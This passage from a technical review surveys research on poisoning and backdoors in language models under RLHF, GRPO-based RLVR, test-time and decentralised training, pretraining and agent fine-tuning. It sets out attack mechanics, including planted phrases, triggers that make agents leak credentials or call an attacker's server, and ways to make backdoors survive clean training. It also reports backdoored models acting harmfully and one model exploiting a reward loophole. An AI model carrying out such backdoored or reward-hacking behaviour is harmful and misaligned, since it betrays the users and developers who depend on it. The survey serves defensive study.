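Five percent of the dataset Rando and Tramèr used is about 2,100 conversations. One annotator in a team of twenty could produce that many if everyone did an equal share and nobody checked the work. Rando and Tramèr think such rates are probably impractical, but add that companies that automatically train on feedback from millions of chat users may be more exposed. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't expose the attacker, because preference data about safety is supposed to contain such prompts.

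The attack by a single annotator also relies on the same person writing the prompt and ranking the answers, as in the original data collection. Rando and Tramèr mention that developers could split these jobs. The Bradley-Terry calculation suggests that this would help a great deal. If attackers make up 5 percent of the annotators and the developer assigns the ranking at random, honest annotators rank 95 percent of the triggered prompts. The reward gap on those prompts then stays at ln(95/5) = 2.94 in favor of the answer that honest annotators prefer. An attacker who could choose which prompts to rank would avoid this limit.

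Annotators would also find it hard to use the efficient attacks, because Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the entire dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues assume the attacker also has a clean model trained on it. The best pairs to flip also differ between models. The most influential 0.5 percent for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22 percent, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train therefore loses much of the benefit of choosing which pairs to flip.

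Unlike an annotator, the publisher of a dataset can see every pair, write both the prompts and the labels, and poison any share of them, limited only by the risk of discovery. Baumgärtner and colleagues describe training on public datasets as common practice, because collecting comparisons is expensive. A developer who does this could realistically be training on data that is several percent poisoned.

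## Poisoned prompts and answers under automatically checked rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program decides whether each answer is correct, so an attacker has no preference labels to flip. For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, out of their experiments and called it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". This holds for preference labels, but the developer still needs prompts, which often come from outside, and in some systems other parties also supply answers. Sanderson and colleagues excluded outside answers by assuming that one developer trains the model centrally on a trusted provider's computers. Other researchers have planted unwanted behaviour through both prompts and answers.

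### One score for every token

In GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. The algorithm cannot identify which words led to the correct result, so it reinforces the calculation along with anything else the answer contains.

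Suppose a mathematics problem has 12 sampled answers, of which four are correct and eight are wrong. Three of the correct answers contain a phrase planted by an attacker, and the other nine answers are clean. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Correct answers get an advantage of +1.41 and wrong ones −0.71, so training reinforces the phrase along with three of the four correct answers.

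The wrong answers also help the attacker because none of them contains the phrase. The advantages of the answers with the phrase add up to 3 × 1.414 = 4.24, and those of the answers without it to 1.414 − 8 × 0.707 = −4.24. Training therefore pushes the model toward the phrase, even though the clean correct answer earned the same reward. The phrase only has to appear alongside correct results, whereas attackers of game-playing agents usually had to arrange a reward for the target action. Once the model writes the phrase in every answer, right or wrong, the advantages of the answers containing it sum to zero, so training does not push the model to drop it.

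The push toward the planted answers weakens as the other answers improve. If six of the nine answers without the phrase were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the three planted ones would add up to 1.73. If all 12 were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of the reasoning. Blagoev and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop an attacker, because scoring a step doesn't involve judging every word in it.

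### Answers from a dishonest participant

Blagoev and colleagues studied decentralised GRPO, in which several participants train their own models but share the work of answering prompts. They exchange answers as text, and each participant scores all the answers with the same checking program and updates its own model as if that model had written them. An attacker who takes part therefore doesn't have to wait for the victim's model to produce the unwanted text by chance, as an attacker on RLHF does.

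In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious. Each training step used 32 prompts with 12 answers each, and the checking program tested only the final result of a calculation or the output of code. For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For code, they trained a coding model of the same size to solve mathematical problems in Python. They repeated each experiment five times and measured how often the honest participants' models showed the planted behaviour.

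| Planted behaviour | Task | Result within 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | Mathematics | Almost 100% success, after about 40 steps |
| The false claim that 2 and 2 make 5 | Mathematics | About 90% success |
| Needlessly long but correct answers | Mathematics | Answers more than twice as long |
| Use of a code library that the attacker could own | Code | Just over 50% success |

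To teach the false equation 2 + 2 = 5, the attacker submitted solutions that had the error in an intermediate step but ended with the right result, so they passed the check. The honest models learned the error, and it sometimes led them to a wrong final result. Their accuracy dropped sharply on new questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. In many of the cases counted as failures of the attack, the model still got the sum wrong but gave a number other than 5.

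The code attack did worst partly because the attacker's library offered only the four basic arithmetic operations. The models often solved a problem without needing any of them, or called a function that the library didn't have, such as exponentiation. Blagoev and colleagues counted both as failures, even when the program had imported the library. That count may understate the danger, since Python runs a library's code as soon as a program imports it. The attacker could also leave the library harmless until the model is in use.

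Most of these attacks are poisoning without a backdoor. An owner would soon notice an irrelevant phrase in nearly every answer. The false equation comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only when a problem calls for that sum.

With 3-billion-parameter models, most attacks took longer to succeed. This fits the formula, because better honest answers leave the planted ones with a smaller advantage. Compared with the smaller model, the attack on answer length worked better and the code attack did about as well.

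Blagoev and colleagues also calculated how many poisoned answers an attacker needs. If all the poisoned answers are correct and all the honest ones wrong, the total push toward the planted text is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of poisoned answers. The push is strongest when half the answers are poisoned, and when one fifth are, it is still 80 percent as strong.

A malicious participant has more power when each participant picks its own prompts and supplies all the answers to them. It can then choose problems that suit the attack and decide which answers compete with the poisoned ones. In this setup, the false-equation attack remained nearly as successful as the share of malicious participants fell. When all participants answered the same prompts, the phrase attack failed when that share was very low.

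Hiding the correct results from the participants didn't stop the attacks. The attacker instead solved each problem several times and treated the most common result as correct. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference. The researchers also tried two filters for incoming answers, but neither stopped the attack on answer length.

These attacks don't yet threaten many real systems. Blagoev and colleagues know of a few test deployments of decentralised reinforcement learning, but no actively used system that pays its participants.

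### Prompts that reward compliance

Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in models that generated all their own answers by adding prompts with reference answers to the training set. Each poisoned prompt combines the trigger, an ordinary problem and a harmful request so that the model can earn the reward for the problem only if it also complies with the request. The checking program tests only whether the result is correct, so it gives the reward as usual.

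As in RLHF, the model has to comply with a harmful request by chance before training can reinforce compliance. Guo and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them, so repeated sampling will produce some. They had the model write eight answers to each prompt. If it complied 10 percent of the time, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one of the eight was harmful. A single rewarded answer among seven refusals has an advantage of 2.65, against −0.38 for each refusal, so even one can shift the model noticeably. If all eight are refusals, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

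The researchers added 200 poisoned prompts to about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 programming problems. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when the trigger was present.

| Model | Before training | After, mathematics | After, science | After, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
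| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The average increase is 55 percentage points. The abstract of *Backdoors in RLVR* reports an average safety loss of 73 percent, which doesn't match these results. Models trained on the same problems without the poison stayed close to their starting rates, at 10.7 to 25.8 percent, so ordinary RLVR didn't cause the increase.

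Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight answers to a request was harmful, so someone who asked only once would get a harmful answer less often. For the 7B Qwen model, the mean harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35, a large increase but much smaller than a success rate of over 60 percent might suggest.

The trigger may also affect an unpoisoned model. On one benchmark, a grader judged 2 percent of the original 7B model's answers to harmful requests to be harmful without the trigger, and 18 percent with it. Other graders found smaller changes or a decrease. After poisoning, the first grader judged 59 percent of answers with the trigger to be harmful, so most of the effect came from training.

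The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned prompts, not their share of the training set. It stayed about the same when the researchers changed the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed. A developer therefore can't count on a larger dataset to dilute the poison.

### How well hidden is the backdoor?

The poisoned models learned their ordinary tasks as well as clean models did. The 7B Qwen model's mathematics score rose from 61.1 to 65.0 percent with the poison and to 64.7 percent without it. The overall reward during training also looked normal, so a developer who watched only these figures would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

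The evidence that the models stayed safe without the trigger is weaker. Guo and colleagues measured how often a model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models scored within 0.6 points of models given the same training without poison. But the original models scored only 27.6 to 38.4 percent before any of this training. Poison that barely lowers the scores of such unreliable models might still be noticeable in a model with reliable safety behaviour.

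The low scores are also hard to reconcile with other results. Llama 3 8B had the lowest starting score, 27.6 percent, yet before poisoning it gave a harmful answer to only 9 percent of triggered requests, even with eight tries per request. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model complied with 1 to 4 percent of the requests in two collections of prompts meant to get around safety training. The tests used different prompts and graders, which may explain the gap. A convincing test of stealth would use models that score well on the safety measure before poisoning.

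The poisoned prompts may be easier to find than the trained behaviour. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger, a lengthy set of instructions, is easier to detect than the short phrases that work in SFT. Harmful requests also stand out more in a collection of mathematics problems than in preference data about safety, so a simple search could catch many of them.

### Compared with poisoned examples and preferences

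Guo and colleagues compared their attack on RLVR with backdoors planted through SFT and RLHF, training only on poisoned data. SFT needed the fewest examples, with about 50 matching what RLVR achieved with 200. RLHF was the hardest to poison, as Rando and Tramèr's experiments would suggest.

Poisoning through RLVR worked better than poisoning through SFT on requests unlike those in training. Guo and colleagues tested 3B Qwen models on harmful tasks for AI agents and on writing harmful code. After RLVR with 200 poisoned prompts, the attack succeeded 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent after SFT with 200 poisoned examples and 21.7 percent for the original model. The researchers' explanation is that SFT teaches the model particular pairs of prompts and answers, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever harmful answers the model produces itself.

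SFT also reduced the model's safety without the trigger more than RLVR did. The safety score fell from 33.6 to 25.5 percent after SFT with 200 examples, and to 32.1 percent after RLVR. The low starting score limits what can be concluded about stealth, but the comparison is still useful because both methods started from the same model.

The attack also worked on a small model that reasons at length before answering, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 22.5 to 84.2 percent after poisoned mathematics training. The attack succeeded on 83 percent of the shortest chains of reasoning and 87 percent of the longest, so reasoning longer didn't help the model resist the trigger.

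### When the majority decides what is correct

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model keeps training on the questions it receives, without reference answers. It answers each question many times, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Anyone who can send the model questions can therefore add prompts to its training data.

Khattar and colleagues tested this by training five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, mixing in 60 harmful prompts for every 100 problems. Plain harmful prompts usually made the models safer. The share of harmful answers to new prompts of the same kind fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and prompt collection and rose in only one. Refusals tend to end in the same words, so they easily win the vote, while harmful answers differ from one another and split it.

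The result changed when the researchers tied each harmful request to a mathematics problem. For Llama 3 8B, they used requests tailored to that model, which had already drawn harmful answers about 90 percent of the time. After training, the model complied with 45 percent of the prompts in a separate set, up from about 1 percent. This attack has no trigger, and it is easy to notice because the model's accuracy in mathematics fell to 3.3 percent, whereas ordinary training raised it to 14 percent.

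Combined prompts built from requests that the model nearly always refused had much less effect. Harmful compliance rose somewhat during the first 100 steps and then returned to its original level.

A model can also become less safe without an attacker. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics problems, the share of harmful answers on one test rose by 2 to 16 percentage points across the five models. They suggest that the models had learned to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones.

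### A laboratory with its own prompts and answers

The attack on decentralised GRPO would fail in a laboratory that generates all its own answers, because outsiders could not submit any. Guo and colleagues' attack would still work there if even a small part of the prompts came from outside. It would fail only if the laboratory also wrote all its own prompts or removed the poisoned ones before training.

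Leading laboratories get some of their prompts from outside. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build reinforcement-learning tasks. They found that laboratories increasingly build tasks themselves but also buy them from start-ups and data suppliers. Suppliers can sell the same tasks to several customers, so a poisoned set could reach more than one laboratory. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

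A task usually consists of a prompt and a grader, the program or model that scores the answer. A dishonest task supplier could therefore have more control than the attacker in Guo and colleagues' experiments, who does not change the grader. If the supplier's grader gave extra reward for the target behaviour when the trigger was present, this would be the same kind of reward poisoning used against game-playing agents.

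Buyers inspect what they buy, though not necessarily for backdoors. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about tasks that a model can pass by cheating. They also wanted tasks of suitable difficulty, and several mentioned a minimum success rate of 2 to 3 percent. Such a rule would discard poisoned prompts that the model always refuses but keep those it occasionally complies with, which are the ones that can plant a backdoor.

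Even answers that a model generates itself can contain outside text if the model can use the internet during training. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) considers a model that consults an outside source when it sees the trigger. The attacker plants this behavior during SFT, and clean reinforcement learning can then strengthen it.

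## What reinforcement learning does to a backdoor planted earlier

Researchers who have followed backdoors from pretraining or SFT through later clean training report that some nearly disappear while others stay as strong as they were. In one set of experiments, clean training made a planted behaviour that had almost never appeared show up most of the time.

### Early evidence from safety training

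In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and inserted security flaws when it gave the following year. Another responded to a fixed marker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of flaws up to fivefold. Neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains against them, didn't either. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the backdoor.

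Hubinger and colleagues used PPO for the reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents*. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that, in one configuration, the model inserted slightly more flaws after this training than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered random variation and a general improvement in the model's coding as possible explanations.

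Later attempts to reproduce the result were less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that repeated a hostile phrase whenever the marker was present. The researchers used only supervised training to try to remove the backdoor. Training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly removed it from one model, while training on answers written in the style of a pirate removed or nearly removed it from four. But when the researchers trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, it faded early in training and returned later. A backdoor that rarely works after training may therefore still be present.

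### Clean preference training after poisoned examples

Sanderson and colleagues found that later training can almost completely suppress a backdoor. They poisoned the SFT stage of Llama 3 8B and of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so that the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. With 2 percent of the refusal examples poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after SFT. They then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, without any poison, using either DPO or PPO. Both methods reduced the success rate to nearly zero at every model size.

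The result changed when they also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger. The table shows what happened to Qwen3 1.7B with DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the effects of the two poisons additive, because each one makes the final backdoor stronger. The term is a little loose, since the effect of SFT poison lasted through DPO only when the preference data contained some poison too.

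The researchers also conclude that an attacker with a total budget of 1.5 percent does better to split it between the stages. The percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes, though. Half a percent of the 4,500 refusal examples is about 22 examples, while 1 percent of the preference pairs is about 425, if the researchers used the whole harmlessness dataset of roughly 42,500 pairs. On that assumption, the split attack needed about 450 poisoned items and the attack on DPO alone about 640, so splitting reduces the number of poisoned items by more than the percentages suggest. The combination in the last row, which the researchers describe as a larger budget, contains only about 300 items, which may explain its lower success rate.

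With PPO, the attack worked only when both the SFT data and the preference data were poisoned. Clean PPO suppressed the backdoor planted during SFT. When the SFT data were clean, PPO with a reward model trained on 5 percent flipped preference pairs produced almost no harmful answers. Poisoning 2 percent of the SFT data and 5 percent of the preference pairs produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The combination failed on Qwen3 1.7B even when the researchers flipped 10 percent of the pairs.

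The sampling argument for poisoned human preferences predicts this pattern, because a poisoned reward model has few harmful answers to reinforce unless poisoned SFT has already taught the model to write them. The argument doesn't explain why the smallest model resisted. The result for clean SFT data is also hard to reconcile with that of Rando and Tramèr, who reported that poisoning 5 percent of the preferences was enough without poisoned SFT. Sanderson and colleagues used different models and judged success by compliance instead of reward scores, and either difference could help explain the discrepancy.

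Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" because testing each poison alone can make both look harmless. Their evidence comes mainly from one attacker who uses the same trigger in both training stages. When they used a different trigger in each stage, as two unconnected attackers would, the poisons did little to strengthen each other. In one test with Llama 3 8B, they poisoned 1 percent of the SFT data and 1 percent of the DPO data. Scored by a clean reward model, the final model's answers averaged 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With PPO instead of DPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect.

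Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments can't establish this, because the poisoned preference training started from a model whose backdoor was still active. That training may have maintained the backdoor rather than reactivated a dormant one. Their three-stage pipeline is a better test because clean DPO came between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO. In that pipeline, poisoned PPO failed to reactivate the backdoor in either Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. A backdoor planted during DPO did persist into PPO with the poisoned reward model. Clean DPO apparently weakened the SFT backdoor too much for poisoned PPO to reactivate it, though some trace may have remained in the weights.

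### Backdoors planted in pretraining

An attacker who can only publish text on the web may still be able to plant a backdoor in a model through its pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a backdoor would last until the model became an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker, who can later replace the program without changing the model.

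After pretraining, every model went through SFT, DPO on safety preferences and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks, all on clean data. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer contained the command.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on a particular organization's computers, so a user's own request could activate the backdoor. They also wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as a note about a software change.

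For the 4B model trained on stated rules, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.0 percent of prompts after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after GRPO. Each figure is the average of three training runs that differed by several points, so the changes between stages are too small to interpret. The table gives the results after GRPO for all combinations.

| Form of the poison and trigger | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
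|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules, ordinary text | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Stated rules, rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Imitation conversations, ordinary text | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Imitation conversations, rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack worked better on larger models, but results varied widely between runs. With stated rules and ordinary text, success ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent across the three runs of the 1.7B model. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. They haven't tested models close to the size of commercial ones.

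Allowing 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. In one attempt, the 4B model ran the command on 50.9 percent of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 1.8 percent of prompts with the rare one. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8 percent chance, at least one of 32 independent attempts would succeed on about 44 percent of them. The measured figure is 10.5 percent, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the chance per attempt averages about 17 percent.

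Part of the difference between the triggers comes from how they were tested. Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary trigger with requests for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, they used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Models with the backdoor almost never ran the command on ordinary shell tasks or on the rare-string tasks without the string, and models without poison never ran it. But the controls they describe don't include setup requests with other file paths, so part of the 92.7 percent may come from a model that has learned to run the command for setup requests in general.

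With both triggers, stated rules work much better than imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because later chat training overwrites the response pattern that conversations teach, while prose teaches something closer to a belief, which clean training never contradicts. The imitation conversations may also have been at a disadvantage because they used chat formats other than the final model's, as an outside attacker would have to. Either way, the result is bad for defenders, because poison in plain prose is harder to filter out than poison laid out as a chat.

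SFT made the backdoor easier to detect. Straight after pretraining, the 4B model had not yet learned to answer in the agent's format, so it ran the command on an average of only 30.2 percent of ordinary-trigger prompts, with individual runs ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 percent. A test at that stage could easily have missed the backdoor.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent corresponds to about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string, in one training run each. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the text, the final 4B model still ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4 percent of prompts, compared with none when the string was absent.

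### Agents built on a compromised model

Developers often start from someone else's model and train it further for their own tasks. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025) poisoned 5 percent of the SFT examples for a customer-service agent, based on a 7B Qwen model, so that a trigger made it send customers' data to an outside server. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, using GRPO on 200 clean tasks with a reward for completing the task. Over three passes through the tasks, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

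Boisvert and colleagues explain that the reward does not discourage the backdoor, since an agent can leak data and still complete the task. A simpler reason is that the training tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent probably never leaked anything during GRPO. In that case, even a reward designed to penalize leaks would have had no leaks to act on.

Zhan and colleagues followed a similar backdoor through both SFT and GRPO. Their agents fix software problems, but a trigger comment in the code made them send secret credentials to the attacker. At the start, all three models did this on every triggered input. The developer's clean training was 3,000 SFT updates followed by 150 GRPO steps, which rewarded the agents for solving the problem or coming close.

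| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Almost all of the loss happened during SFT. In a second test, with the trigger near the beginning of the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during GRPO. Chance could produce a difference of six inputs out of 100, and Zhan and colleagues say they can't yet explain the increases or tell whether the increases would recur.

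Clean SFT can weaken a backdoor without including the trigger because the same weights produce triggered and ordinary behaviour. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to take the target action on triggered inputs. Let $G_{\text{bd}}$ be its gradient, and $G_{\text{cl}}$ the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples. After one small clean update with learning rate $\eta$, the new weights $\theta'$ give

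$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and the clean update weakens the backdoor by raising its loss. If they point in similar directions, the clean update strengthens the backdoor. If they are perpendicular, the update has no effect on the backdoor. These results are approximate and hold only for small steps.

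An attacker who understands this can prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Before releasing the model, Zhan and colleagues trained it further to lower the backdoor loss and align the two gradients, using their own clean examples as a stand-in for the developer's. For the 7B model, the backdoor then succeeded 74 percent of the time after the developer's SFT and 76 percent after GRPO. The extra training had cut the backdoor loss about thirtyfold, from roughly 0.00002 to 0.0000006. Measuring the success rate before release couldn't reveal this difference, because the model is almost certain to take the target action at either loss.

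The strength of the original backdoor may also explain why Boisvert and colleagues saw it weaken so little during clean SFT. In a separate experiment, they started from models whose training data was 25 or 50 percent poisoned, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90 percent after thousands of clean examples.

In Zhan and colleagues' study, planting the backdoor in the largest model (30B) reduced the share of benchmark problems it solved from 33.7 to 6.7 percent. The developer's training didn't restore its performance, so anyone who compared the model with the original would have noticed that something was wrong.

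### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

In the experiments with agents so far, the planted action did not help the agent earn its reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai and colleagues planted an action that does. During SFT, they taught a model to send the user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply in its answer. The server returns correct answers, so a model that calls it scores better than one that works alone, and clean reinforcement learning rewards the call.

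Lai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. After SFT, the models called the server in 0 to 0.2 percent of answers, too rarely for an ordinary check to find. The researchers then ran GRPO on unmodified questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and database queries. By the end, the models called the server in 40 to 98 percent of answers to training questions and 13 to 30 percent of answers to questions from datasets they had not trained on.

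Even such a rare behaviour can take over. Suppose a model makes the call in 0.2 percent of its answers, and GRPO samples eight answers to each question. The chance that a group contains at least one call is $1 - 0.998^8$, or 1.6 percent, so about 4 of every 256 groups contain one. If the question is too hard for the model, the answer with the call is the only correct one in its group. It gets an advantage of 2.65, and the seven wrong answers get −0.38 each. The other 252 groups contain no calls, so nothing in them directly discourages calling. As the call becomes more common, more groups contain it, and its frequency rises faster.

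A single correct answer in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$. Lai and colleagues used groups of 4 for Qwen3-8B, which gives 1.73, and groups of 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the version without a trigger, which gives 3.87. Qwen3-8B also produced only 64 answers per training step, while Haiku produced 512 (16 for each of 32 questions). At a rate of 0.2 percent, Qwen would have made about one call every eight steps and Haiku about one every step. This may partly explain why the increase began around step 40 for Haiku but only after step 144 for Qwen.

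Measurements from the Qwen run support this account. Answers that called the server had a higher average advantage than other answers from about step 80, well before calls became common. However, Lai and colleagues also report a call rate of exactly zero for the first 144 steps, which would leave no such answers to measure until then. The reported zero may be rounded or based on a sample. Another Qwen run, which began with calls in about 2 percent of answers, gives clearer evidence. As the call rate rose to 97 percent, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44 to 97 percent. This would look like excellent progress to the developer, although most of the improvement came from the attacker's server.

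Reinforcement learning doesn't always amplify a backdoor. When Lai and colleagues started from a second Qwen model with less SFT poison, the same 600 steps of GRPO failed to strengthen the backdoor. A run of that length samples about 38,000 answers, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear. When the Haiku experiment was repeated with three random seeds, calls increased every time, but they reached only 40 to 65 percent of training answers, compared with 98 percent in the main run.

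#### With a trigger

A model that calls an unknown server for every question is easy to catch, so Lai and colleagues also trained models to make the call only when the prompt contained a trigger. For the trigger, they chose a stock instruction that already appears in many public question sets, so that the clean training data would contain it without the attacker's help.

Qwen3-8B's call rate on unfamiliar questions with the trigger rose from about 1 to 30 percent in 220 steps, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Haiku's rate with the trigger rose from near zero to about 73 percent within 100 steps, but it also made the call on about 7 percent of prompts without the trigger. The attack needed 30 poisoned SFT examples for Qwen and 9 for Haiku.

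#### Planted preferences

The server's replies can also change what the model says when it doesn't call the server. Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for a particular brand of 3D printer to each correct answer, with an instruction to copy the recommendation. The reward depended only on the correct answer, but GRPO also reinforced the copied recommendation, as it had the irrelevant phrase in the attack on decentralised GRPO.

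The researchers then put 103 new questions about 3D printers to Qwen3-8B. During training, the share of answers that mentioned the planted brand rose from 7 to 68 percent, while the share that mentioned the brand the model originally preferred fell from 64 to 21 percent. The same method worked with code containing a security flaw. In answers that made no call to the server, the share of insecure code rose from 6 to 72 percent, while it stayed at 2 percent for a model without SFT poison.

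Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, describing it as an attempt to make it advertise a product. This stopped the planted preference, but Haiku still sent users' questions to the attacker's server, because a request for an answer doesn't look like an advertisement. A safety classifier and a language-model auditor also mostly missed these calls.

The attack depends on conditions that a developer can control. The training environment must allow connections to the open internet, and the attacker's server must stay available throughout the run. The server must also have the answers. In these experiments, it could look up every training and test question in public datasets. If the questions were private, it would have to answer them better than the model being trained, which is hard if that model is among the best available.

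### What the later training rewards

Most of these results fit the explanation that later training strengthens a planted behaviour if it earns more reward than the alternatives and weakens it if it earns less. If the behaviour never occurs during that training, it mostly stays unchanged. Lai and colleagues expect both the strengthening and the weakening, but they tested only a behaviour that raises reward. The explanation as a whole is an inference from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, including model size and training length.

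| Planted behaviour | Clean later training | Effect on reward | Success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a server with correct answers, Lai and colleagues | GRPO on questions | Raises it | 0–0.2% → 40–98% |
| Leak of customer data, Boisvert and colleagues | GRPO on service tasks | None; trigger absent | 99.7% → 99.6% |
| Harmful command, 4B model with ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues | GRPO on command-line tasks | None; trigger apparently absent | 91.3% → 92.7% |
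| Leak of credentials, 7B model, Zhan and colleagues | GRPO on software tasks | None; trigger apparently absent | 20% → 20% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, Sanderson and colleagues | DPO or PPO for harmlessness | Lowers it | Over 90% → near 0% |

An older experiment shows why sampling matters. In *Taken out of context* (2023), the reward function contained a loophole that gave almost ten times as much reward for answers in German. One model had been fine-tuned on documents describing a German-speaking chatbot. After 500 updates, it was answering in German 88 percent of the time. A control model, whose fine-tuning data differed by less than 10 percent, never found the loophole and settled at a reward of 0.94, compared with 9.16 for the first model. German answers earned the same reward in both runs, but the control model apparently never produced any.

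The two studies that used clean DPO also fit. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both took their preference pairs from the same Anthropic dataset, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. Sanderson's backdoor does the opposite, and it disappeared. Hu's backdoor involves commands for setting up software, which the dataset doesn't cover, and it stayed. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues trained much more lightly, with about 220 updates at a fifth of the learning rate. Sanderson and colleagues would have made roughly 2,700 updates if they used the whole dataset.

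Clean PPO removed the backdoor, which is harder to explain. Unlike DPO, PPO trains only on the model's own answers. Sanderson's models already refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, so they should rarely have produced the planted behaviour during clean PPO. The most likely reason is that training on harmful requests without the trigger also changed how the models answered requests with it. The trigger was an everyday sentence, and the requests were otherwise of the same kind.

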